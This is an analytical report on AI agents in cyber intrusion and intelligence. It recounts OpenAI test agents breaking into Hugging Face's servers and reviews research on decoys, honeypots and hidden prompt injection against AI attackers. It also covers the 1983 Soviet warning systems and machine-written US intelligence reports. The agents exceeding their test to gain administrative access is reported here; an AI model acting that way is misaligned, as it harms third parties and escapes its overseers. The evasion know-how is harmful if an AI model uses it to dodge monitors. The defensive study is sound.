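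OpenAI says that a system it has since deployed, which monitors the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's assessment of its own product in hindsight, and an earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. OpenAI is also building a mechanism that ends a test automatically if staff do not respond to an alert in time, but this would have made no difference on 27 June, because staff did respond. The company's plan to specify which behaviour requires escalation and who may halt a run addresses the mistake made that day more directly.

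### Hours to break in, nine days to identify the intruder

Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrative access to several groups of servers. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show that 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

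Hugging Face also used AI, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts its security alerts with bringing the attack to light. But according to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several security tools had registered signs of the intrusion, and the alerts did not receive a high enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Lee writes that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. A system that compares each signal separately with a threshold will ignore weak signals even when together they amount to strong evidence.

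After the intrusion, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

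Some of the evidence was unintentionally misleading. The agents had left long monologues and test code that responders could not distinguish from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not be sure what was real. An opponent who wanted to waste investigators' time could leave such material deliberately.

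Through faster analysis, Hugging Face learned what had happened but not who had done it. In its statement of 16 July, the company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model had carried it out. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model without restrictions, but both guesses were wrong. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

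OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. While following up the alert of 19 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was the source.

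That was nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face. Attribution had taken more than fifteen times as long as the agents needed to go from one server to administrative access. The server's name alone was weak evidence, since an intruder could have planted it, or OpenAI could have been another victim. The matching credentials were much more convincing, but the companies discovered the match only because each told the other something confidential. Attribution would probably have taken longer between two hostile intelligence services, which would have good reason not to share such information.

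Anthropic had an easier task in 2025 because the attackers were its customers and it could examine their accounts and requests. In both cases, the company running the model had evidence that the targets lacked. At OpenAI, nobody had yet connected that evidence to the intrusion.

Hugging Face shut the agents out within three days. That would be a failure for an intelligence service that hoped to read a target's files for years, so the case does not show that spies can now do without human approval. Human approval does not guarantee secrecy either, since the operators of the 2025 campaign approved the main steps and Anthropic still found them.

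### What a counterattack would have hit

Hugging Face did not need to know who the intruder was to cut off its access. A counterattack would have needed a target, and the nearest targets belonged to innocent third parties. The agents had sent many of their commands from a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using for a different purpose. They had also stored files in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. According to OpenAI (2026), its models used four outside accounts on four services during the incident, one of them as a relay. Some of the agents' traffic passed through public pages on Hugging Face itself, so a program that automatically traced the traffic and counterattacked might have hit Hugging Face's own website.

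Snowden's objection to MonsterMind, that an automatic counterattack would hit a bystander, closely fits this case. The bystander would have been Modal's customer, whose machine also held logs of what the agents had done. Hugging Face recovered some of those logs while stopping the intrusion and used them to reconstruct the attack. A counterattack that wiped the machine could have destroyed the logs. It also would not have reached the agents, because they were running on OpenAI's computers and could have looked for another relay.

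A program that traced the attack one step further would have found OpenAI's research network. Disabling that network might have stopped the agents, but it would also have damaged the systems of a company that had neither ordered the attack nor known about it. If OpenAI had automated its response in the same way, its defences would have treated the retaliation as an unprovoked attack by Hugging Face.

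Schneier expects that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The slow attribution would have made the crisis harder to settle. Before 20 July, the model's owner could have sincerely denied responsibility and still been wrong. A hotline between the two governments would only have passed on the false denial, unless their technical staff could also compare evidence as the two companies did.

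The incident also gives future attackers an excuse. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. OpenAI made that easier to believe by bringing in CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its models had done. A government whose AI agents were found in a foreign network could also claim that a test had gone wrong. It would be much less likely to let outsiders examine its records, and the victim would have to decide whether to believe the claim without that evidence.

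## Decoys built to mislead AI intruders

An AI agent inside a network chooses its next step based on what it reads there, so the network's owner can mislead it by planting false material. Security staff have long done this to human intruders, mainly to raise an alarm, since no legitimate user should touch a fake password. An intelligence service may also want the opponent to believe a decoy and act on it. In experiments since 2024, decoys have both exposed and misled AI agents, but the results vary greatly with the agent and with what its operator has told it about decoys.

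### False passwords, false machines and text written for agents

A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that does no real work. A honeytoken is a smaller decoy, such as a file that nobody needs to open or a false password that raises an alarm when someone tries it. Both can fool people as well as programs.

Other decoys work only on language models. A model receives both its instructions and the material it is studying as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A defender can therefore plant an instruction in a file server's greeting, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may follow it. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) wrapped such instructions in codes that stop a terminal from displaying them. A person who logs in sees an ordinary greeting, while the agent reads the raw text, which includes the hidden instruction.

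Planted text can also trigger a model's safeguards. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) describes "context bombing", in which an agent reads a request for help making anthrax and stops working. An intelligence service could avoid this by using a model without safeguards.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) found in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* that plain misinformation often works better than an instruction, because models sometimes recognise an instruction as manipulation and refuse it. A log entry with the false claim that all known flaws had been fixed was enough to make an agent stop considering them.

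### What agents miss and what they notice

Agents can fall for decoys that a person would probably avoid. One followed a link whose address contained the words "no_hackers" and "thisIsATrap". Another found a folder labelled as private documents, which held 250 nested folders, and reached the innermost one in each of 20 trials. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues suggest that models learn from textbook examples in which an exposed password does give access, and that they tend to exhaust one lead before trying another.

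An agent can also notice details that a hurried person would miss, because it can send many test requests and compare the answers. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from ARTEX, an attack program that coordinates several agents. In one run, ARTEX rejected a planted secret because the page that supplied it returned a success message even when asked to contact a closed port. In another, ARTEX discovered that a leaked administrator password was a decoy, but then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine. A person who had spotted the fake password would probably have distrusted the whole file.

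An agent may also miss a decoy because it has no reason to look. In an exploratory test in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model found a real key on a badly configured page and used it to export the protected records. It needed six requests and never touched the decoys beside its path.

### From easy test machines to current attackers

In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues tested their defence, Mantis, on three very easy practice machines. They ran three attack programs on GPT-4o, and two of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well, repeating each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the attack programs captured the target in 6 to 10 of every 10 runs. With it, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent of runs. In about 95 per cent of runs, Mantis either trapped the attack program in an endless set of folders or made it open a connection that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine.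 In the Hugging Face case, the machine the defender took control of might have belonged to Modal's innocent customer.

A year later, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted ten pieces of false text on each of 11 practice machines as a defence. An agent running on GPT-4o attacked each machine three times with the false text in place and three times without it. The agent gained full control of several undefended machines but never got past the first stage on a defended one.

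These success rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and AI intruders were rare at the time. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr put decoy servers on the public internet for about three months for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The servers recorded 8,130,731 break-in attempts, only eight of which appeared to come from AI agents. By late August 2026, espionage groups were using ARTEX in real intrusions.

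Roh and colleagues tested ARTEX, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Before each attack, a defending model read the web application's source code, listed up to ten likely points of attack and planned decoys. A router, a program in front of the application, then monitored each visitor. If a visitor used a false credential, opened a decoy or attacked a listed point, the router sent all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which the intruder could break into without harming the original.

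Other defences leave the real target within reach and try to make the decoy more attractive. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a defence that changes its false responses as the attack develops and was tested against eight agents. Ghifiardi's main experiment tested whether decoys add any benefit once a defender has fixed the vulnerability. A small model had 20 attempts at a page that leaked a real key, 20 after the page had been removed, and 20 with a false key in place of the real one.

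| Experiment | Attacker | Real target compromised without the defence | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues, 40 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, same 40 tasks | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, 20 new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| *AgentTrap* | Eight agents | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Ghifiardi | Small local model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

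Ghifiardi's model also failed all 20 times when the page had been removed, so the false key prevented nothing that removal didn't. But the false key did expose the intruder in 19 of 20 sessions. A defender who knows about a security hole should therefore close it, and can then put an alarm in its place.

The router is more useful against holes that the defender doesn't know about. It identified ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the original 40 tasks. ARTEX's attack then worked on the copy in 14 of those tasks and in 12 of the 20 new ones, which is good evidence that the router had diverted working attacks. However, Roh and colleagues ran each task only once per defence, and nine of the 40 ARTEX runs with decoys gave no valid result. They also didn't test simply blocking the same visitors, which might have protected the application equally well.

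Unlike blocking, though, decoys could mislead ARTEX's operator. Across the 120 tasks in which ARTEX faced decoys, it reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In 20 of these cases it had not broken into anything, so the decoy alone produced the false finding. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but its instructions gave examples of likely decoys, so the difference may not come from the model.

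### How many decoys are enough

A decoy can protect real passwords even from an intruder who knows that decoys exist. Suppose the intruder has found a store of passwords and cannot tell which are false. A real one brings a gain of V. A decoy costs C, because the alarm may lose the intruder access that took months to obtain. If a share p of the passwords are decoys, trying one at random gains on average

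(1 − p) × V − p × C

This is positive only if p is below V / (V + C). With V = 10 and C = 40, the limit is 10/50, or 20 per cent. If the store holds eight real passwords, two decoys bring p exactly to the limit. A third raises it to 27 per cent, and the intruder then loses an average of 3.6 per attempt.

An agent that ignores this calculation and tries everything it finds will soon set off an alarm. If 20 per cent of the items in a large store are decoys, the agent has an 11 per cent chance of making ten attempts without hitting one.

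A cautious intruder cannot see the true share of decoys, so it responds to what it believes the share to be. In a study of 130 professional attack testers, cited by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) in *Rouxii*, those told that there might be decoys made less progress, even when they could not reliably identify them. A service might therefore gain by letting opponents know that it uses decoys, as long as it does not reveal which items are false.

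### How intruders adapt

The intruder can reduce C by trying passwords through a disposable machine while keeping a second way into the network. If C falls to 2.5, the limit rises to 80 per cent, and the defender needs more than 32 decoys to protect the same eight passwords. The defender can raise C again by responding to a single alarm by changing every password in the store and searching for other intruders. Blocking a single address would not be enough. The router in Roh's experiment has a similar weakness, because it would treat an attacker who returned under a new identity as an unknown visitor.

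Intruders can also learn to recognise decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues had three freely available models examine networks containing common honeypots, with and without a description of the honeypots' known signs. The description raised the rate of correct identification from 19 to 97 per cent. Agents without it had nearly the same evidence but seldom interpreted it as a sign of deception. Agents given the description mistook the one genuine service for a honeypot only 0.7 per cent of the time.

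Suppose an intruder has a test that recognises 90 per cent of decoys and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of real passwords. Of three decoys and eight real passwords, on average 0.3 decoys and 7.2 real passwords pass. Decoys make up 4 per cent of those that pass, so stealing is worthwhile again. The defender would need more than 18 decoys to raise that share above 20 per cent. It may be easier to remove the signs the test relies on. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey in which 27 per cent of honeypots found on the internet had not been updated for at least 31 months.

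A general warning helps an intruder less than a list of specific signs. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described their tricks to GPT-4o and told it to avoid them, the tricks' success rate fell from 84 to 1 per cent, but the model also rejected 94 per cent of harmless items, and an agent that rejects so much can hardly attack anything. Combining several detectors worked better, with 14 per cent of tricks succeeding and 25 per cent of harmless items rejected. Even then, an agent that met ten tricks had a 78 per cent chance of falling for at least one.

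Defenders can exploit this suspicion by making real targets look fake. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), four models then reached any objective in only 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. OpenAI's Astra model still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs against all nine of the company's tricks combined, and Tracebit says more capable models have been harder to deceive. The company has an interest in the first result, so it needs independent confirmation, but the Astra result is more credible because it counts against the product.

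The intruder can also involve a person in the attack again, and Pasquini and colleagues expected defences like theirs to force this. It slows the attack, and the person, like the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, may have to rely on the agent's own report. In five of its runs, ARTEX called one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine. Someone reading such a report might trust the secret more because the agent seemed to have checked for decoys.

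### What people can decide

Decoys suit human review better than most of a pipeline's outputs, because they are few and staff can approve them before an attack. The defending model in one of Roh's experiments planned 241 decoy items for 39 applications. A person spending three minutes on each item could review them all in about 12 hours.

Roh and colleagues also let a model add decoys during an attack, together with stricter rules for the router, and found no significant improvement over the decoys planned beforehand. There were too few runs to rule out a moderate benefit, but there is so far little evidence that a service loses much by requiring a person to approve every decoy in advance.

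The reviewer should ask who else might find each decoy. When a service's own staff use AI agents, it is less safe to assume that only intruders will touch decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a false key it found instead, and lost its access. If a service runs 2,000 agents and each touches a decoy once in 1,000 days, its own agents will cause two alarms a day.

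Text that sets off safeguards could cause similar trouble. If a defender filled its logs with requests about anthrax, safeguards might stop its own investigating agents, much as commercial models' safeguards delayed Hugging Face's investigation.

Automatic responses to a decoy therefore need to be reversible. Ghifiardi's system blocked a visitor for 15 minutes, but Roh's router never returned anyone to the real application. A user it misjudged would have kept working in a false copy. The router misjudged none of the 117 runs of a harmless program that followed links, but that program did not log in, search or upload files as real users do. A person should be able to release a visitor, and should check any work the visitor did in the copy.

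A triggered decoy is strong evidence that someone or something read the false item and used it. If staff put a different false password in each of 50 places, the one an intruder tries also shows where the intruder has been. Certain invisible characters can reveal whether a person or a language model copied the password. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) covers identifying the model and software behind an attack from its behaviour. This still wouldn't establish who was responsible, because many groups can run the same model.

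An opponent who recognises a decoy may also trigger it on purpose to keep the defenders busy. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an intruder could change the information one honeypot presented, and could disable another while it still appeared to be running. Staff therefore need to test decoys regularly, and a decoy that has raised no alarm is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

### When a service collects its own false material

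A false document can return to the service that wrote it. Suppose a service plants a false plan on a server for an opponent to steal. The opponent's agent summarises the plan in a report, and the service intercepts the report. The report now appears to the service's own analysis program as foreign confirmation of the plan. If an ally has stolen the same file and passes on its contents, the program may count two confirmations of a plan its own side invented.

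The public experiments on decoys offer little evidence about this risk, but ARTEX shows how a record can spread between tasks. All its runs shared one database, and in 147 of 176 its tools returned records from other tasks. Roh and colleagues could not tell whether these records helped or misled ARTEX.

The Twenty Committee could keep track of its inventions because there were few of them, but a service with thousands of decoys would need a register recording each false item, who approved it and when to remove it. That register would be very valuable to an opponent, so the service could give its collection programs only a digital fingerprint of each false document, a number that is computed from the file but does not reveal its contents. The programs would compare every incoming file with the fingerprints and hold any match for the few people allowed to see the register.

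Matching fingerprints would catch exact copies but miss a summary or translation, since changing a single comma changes the fingerprint. The register therefore also needs to list the false claims themselves, and someone with access to it should check important reports before they go out. An insider who could submit any document and see whether it matched would be able to find the decoys one by one, so the checking service should restrict and record these queries.

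Deleting a false file after an analysis program has read it is not enough, because the program may already have used it to draw conclusions. Staff can withdraw those conclusions only if the program has recorded which sources it used for each one.

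## Two Soviet warning systems in 1983

An intelligence service can also mislead itself without any planted document, if its collectors report whatever headquarters has told them to look for. The KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, did this in the early 1980s with RYaN (a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack"), a programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. Collectors kept reporting signs of an attack that nobody was planning, and the officers who doubted those signs had little effect. On 26 September 1983, a separate Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

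### A score for Soviet strength

Much of what is public about RYaN's computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The KGB built a computer model in the mid-1970s to compare the overall power of the Soviet Union and the United States. The model held about 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

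The program reduced all this to one number, Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The Politburo, the country's ruling committee, reportedly received the results monthly. The model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60, though they would have preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it had fallen to 45.

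The board's report includes a claim from a redacted source that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence linking the score to any military plan and could not tell how much the score influenced the Politburo.

The actual weights are not public, but a simplified example shows how much depends on them. Suppose the Soviet Union has 80 per cent of American strength in missiles, 40 per cent in industry and 10 per cent in computing. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, its score is

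(5 × 80 + 3 × 40 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 54

With weights of 3, 3 and 4, the score is 40, although nothing about either country has changed. A Politburo member who saw only the score could not have known whether it had moved because the weights changed or because the countries did. The board suspects that these leaders found such a number especially authoritative because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

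The model's analysts also started from the premise that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The score measured superiority but contained no evidence on the most important question, whether the United States intended to attack. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore make war seem closer, even if nobody in Washington had considered starting one.

### Reports made to order

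In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was actively preparing for war. Finding evidence of these preparations became the top priority for KGB stations abroad. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a 1984 KGB catalogue of 292 indicators to watch for, some of them in the White House car park. Other instructions covered blood banks, the slaughter of cattle, and movements of gold and fine jewellery.

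With 292 indicators, some will nearly always look unusual for harmless reasons. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given week, about three will on average, and only one week in twenty will have none. An analyst would need to know how often each indicator occurs in peacetime and how many at once should cause concern. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the East German files that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators or set such a threshold. The board's account of a weighted model may still be right, because the files describe the observers' checklist, not the comparison of national strength.

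From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand for them.

The station kept sending them anyway. One officer forwarded a story about a local blood donor campaign because it matched an item on the list, and in March 1984 headquarters singled out the story as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a British newspaper's account of a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".

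Such cables usually reached Moscow without context, a specific source or the officers' doubts. If a blood drive is as likely in a quiet month as in the month before a war, a report of one should not change anybody's estimate, but the readers in Moscow had no way to judge that. The board describes a cycle in which the leaders' worry led to more reports, which made them more worried. The computer may have been part of this cycle, since even trivial answers from the stations went into the database, and American analysts thought in 1988 that its results might have added to the urgency at headquarters.

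Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, supplied much of this account. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, remembered RYaN's reports differently. He recalled being told regularly that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. If Bakatin was right, Moscow also received plenty of evidence against an attack. But a report that an officer has found nothing does little to reassure a reader who believes the enemy is hiding its preparations.

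### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year the staff used new procedures and simulated moving their forces from normal readiness to general alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on an alert at American bases and to look for signs of an attack. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

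Soviet commanders suspended most flights on 4 November, three days before the exercise began. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a US Air Force report to correct one historian's start date of 2 November, which would have made the suspension look like a response to the exercise. The commanders may have distrusted the exercise in advance, and they may also have been preparing for the public holiday on 7 November. The holiday is partly why American analysts saw little significance in the suspension at the time.

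Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared an attack under cover of the exercise, but that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge". Jones, of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret records, argues that the Kremlin "genuinely did fear" imminent war. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds that Warsaw Pact observers watched calmly and that RYaN was "nowhere near operational". Miles also notes that the link between RYaN and Able Archer rests on Gordievsky's recollections, which several books repeat.

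The East German files support Miles on RYaN. An East German summary dated 7 November, the first day of Able Archer, reports earlier talks in which the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that there were no central decisions on the problem yet. The KGB set up a division to run RYaN only in July 1984. But an unfinished system can still frighten people, and American intelligence detected the air forces' alert, so the evidence for it does not depend on Gordievsky. The public record supports a real alert and some fear, but not the claim that Soviet leaders nearly ordered an attack. The Soviet files that might settle the matter remain closed. Some American files have become harder to find because the State Department removed them from its official history after publishing them, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able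 Archer 83*.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet aircraft were on alert and recommended against raising American readiness. The board calls this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told Perroots that the Soviets might fear an attack. If American forces had gone on alert in response, KGB officers could have reported a real mobilisation as evidence of the attack the Soviets wrongly feared.

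American analysts also had difficulty reviewing their beliefs. In 1984 they twice dismissed the Soviet fear as propaganda and explained away facts that did not fit. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) quotes a former national security adviser's recollection that President Reagan, too, saw the reports as part of a Soviet campaign.

The board recommended that analysts estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they had judged propaganda 80 per cent likely and real fear 20 per cent likely, and had estimated that ignoring a real fear would do 50 times as much harm as believing propaganda. The expected harm would have been 0.2 × 50 = 10 from ignoring the fear and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from taking it seriously. Under those assumptions, the United States should have avoided provocative exercises even though the fear was probably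 not real.

### Five missiles

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and an engineer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. On 26 September the system reported one launch and then four more. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had reached the satellites at an angle that made it look like rocket flames. Petrov did not pass the warning up the chain of command as genuine. He waited for other evidence of an attack, and none came.

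Petrov could compare the warning with knowledge that did not come from the satellites. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, and he later said that five missiles made no sense as the start of a war. He also did not fully trust the system because he knew it was new. The KGB and its East German partners had little experience of early warning. Fischer suggests that they based their indicators partly on the German invasion of 1941 and partly on how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war. KGB officers in London knew from living there that a blood drive was ordinary, but this knowledge did not reach the people who read their reports.

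Petrov also had a second source, ground radar, which was unlikely to make the same mistake. Radar detects a missile by the radio waves it reflects, so sunlight on clouds would not cause the same false alarm. RYaN had many stations, but they worked from the same list and could read the same news. Its organisers also had agents inside NATO headquarters, who obtained details of the alliance's procedures for detecting and resisting a Soviet attack. This second source could not correct the KGB and the East Germans because they fitted what it provided to what they already believed, deciding that the procedures would serve equally well for launching an attack.

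Waiting helped Petrov because the warning would soon be proved right or wrong. By the board's figures, the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, and the radars on the Soviet border about 13. The radars would therefore confirm or refute the warning after about 17 minutes, leaving 13 minutes for a decision that might take the leaders ten. RYaN's staff had weeks between reports, but no date after which the absence of an attack would count against the theory. The board thinks Soviet leaders reconsidered in late 1984 partly because the attack they had expected for more than two years had not come.

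Duty officers were about to have less time to assess a warning. In late 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these could reach Moscow about eight minutes after the first warning, though the board notes that their range was too short. Eight minutes would not have been enough for the leaders to decide, let alone for an officer to wait for a second source. One remedy is to make a country's weapons harder to destroy, so that nobody has to decide before the first missiles land. Mobile launchers, submarines and other weapons likely to survive an attack made up 25 per cent of the Soviet strategic force in 1979, and the board expected them to reach 75 per cent by the late 1990s.

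Finally, Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and his disagreement with the computer affected what his superiors heard. The London officers could complain but still had to file their reports. Wolf was sceptical of RYaN but built an elaborate East German version of it. In 1984 the Soviet foreign minister signed a cable forbidding ambassadors to obstruct the intelligence officers in their embassies, although experienced diplomats might have provided an independent view.

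One correct decision is little evidence that human review is reliable, since someone tossing a coin would have been right half the time. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed if an attack had begun with only a few missiles. On 1 September, 25 days before Petrov's decision, Soviet officers mistook a Korean airliner for a spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. It is also uncertain how much depended on Petrov, because Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a nuclear launch decision could never rest on data from a single system.

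RYaN is weak evidence about automation, because people chose the indicators, wrote the cables and decided what they meant. Its cycle was also slow, with a report every two weeks allowing at most 26 rounds a year. If an analysis program set the questions for a collection program and received the answers within a minute, 26 rounds would take 26 minutes. The collection program might also give no sign that its answers were doubtful, whereas the officers in London at least knew that theirs were worth very little.

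## Intelligence reports produced without a human analyst

Some US intelligence reports now reach their readers before anyone else has read them, whereas the KGB officers in London who doubted RYaN read what they sent to Moscow. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite pictures for the US government, labels reports produced without a human analyst, and the CIA produced its first in 2025. Such a pipeline can run from collection to dissemination without human review. An opponent who fools an early step may therefore mislead a general or a president, who is the first person with a chance to notice.

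### From a picture to a report

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described the label at a conference in June 2025. The words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) frame each report. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. The aim was to let commanders, the defence secretary and the president know that no human had worked on the report.

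NGA's public descriptions leave out many details, but its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* covers the main systems. Collection managers task satellites around the clock, and the agency wants software that continually offers them options for the next image. NGA Maven, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017, then looks for objects in the images. A program of this type learns from images in which people have marked the objects. In a new image, it usually draws a box around a shape, labels the type of object and assigns a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the box counts as a detection, and software calculates the object's ground coordinates.

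Maven passes its detections to analysts and other military systems. ASPEN, a production system that NGA has been modernising since May 2023, is meant to establish what is normal at a place and warn of changes. To produce a simple report without an analyst, software would only have to fill in a template with the type and number of objects, the place and the time, then send it out.

Suppose 20 bombers are parked at an airfield. On a clear day the program finds 95 per cent of them, so it counts 19. The next day thin cloud lowers the detection rate to 60 per cent, and it counts 12. The pipeline reports that seven bombers have left, although none has moved. An analyst who opened the picture would see the cloud and could question the count.

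NGA's label would be accurate on that report. It shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the result, or both, and software fills it in from the details of each product. Breaking Defense compares it to the nutritional information on food packaging. The label does not show whether the report is correct. If 500 of 10,000 reports with the same label were wrong, the label would not help anyone find them.

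NGA has also started a pilot scheme to accredit its computer-vision models, and it trains staff to assess the risks of using them. Accreditation can establish how well a model performs on test images, but it does not establish how well the model will handle cloud on a given day or an opponent's decoys. A program trained to recognise tanks from above may mistake an inflatable tank for a real one, while a person might notice that there are no tracks in the mud. Engineers could train the program to look for tracks as well, but the opponent could then fake them with a tractor.

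Whitworth wanted a person to double-check the machine in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. That check is awkward in warning, where NGA most wants speed and ASPEN's stated purpose is to provide warning faster. Whether a person can check a warning may depend on how much time there is. Petrov could wait about 17 minutes for a second source, and an analyst can look at a picture in much less time.

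Machine reports are still better than nothing where no analyst would have looked. NGA expects that the volume of its data may triple within five to ten years. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a British study of AI in intelligence assessment published by CETaS, argues in its foreword that without automation agencies "risk drowning in data". Seven bombers could really leave a base and go unnoticed because nobody opened the picture. This is a good reason to use machine detections to decide which pictures people open, but a weaker reason to send a president a report that no analyst has read.

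Whitworth has since retired, and the practice has continued. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that senior policymakers receive some AI-generated products with minimal human involvement, though it gives no numbers.

### The CIA's first machine-written report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time the year before. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. In Defense One's longer account of the speech, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis does not say what the report was about, who received it or whether anyone checked it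 first.

A program that writes an assessment in prose has more room for error than one that fills in a template, because it has to choose which sources to rely on and how to express uncertainty. If it changes "may have moved" to "has moved", the report states a possibility as fact, and readers can't detect the change from the finished text.

The CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis said that the software would not do the thinking for analysts. However, key judgements are the short conclusions at the front of an assessment, and some readers read nothing else. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of them may look for evidence that fits it. Comparing drafts with standards seems safer, since software can easily find a missing confidence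 level, but a well-written report based on a false source could still meet every standard.

Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. An officer with ten agents might be able to read everything they wrote, but would have little time to check where the information came from.

In a June 2026 speech, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which is the right way to go" and promised to take "smart risks" with AI and correct course along the way (Insurance Journal, 2026). An intelligence service can correct only the mistakes it discovers, and it may never discover that it believed a deception. During the Second World War, for example, the Germans did not learn that the British controlled their agents.

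Other people still review many US reports before they reach a policymaker. The Cipher Brief's article notes that an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days for comments from other agencies, source validation and approval. It proposes redesigning these steps. Some of the waiting is surely wasted, but it also gives colleagues at other agencies a chance to point out that a supposedly new source is one of theirs.

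### Shaping an opponent, and delegating the senses

Two articles in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* start from very different ideas of what intelligence is for. Both give their authors' views, not CIA policy.

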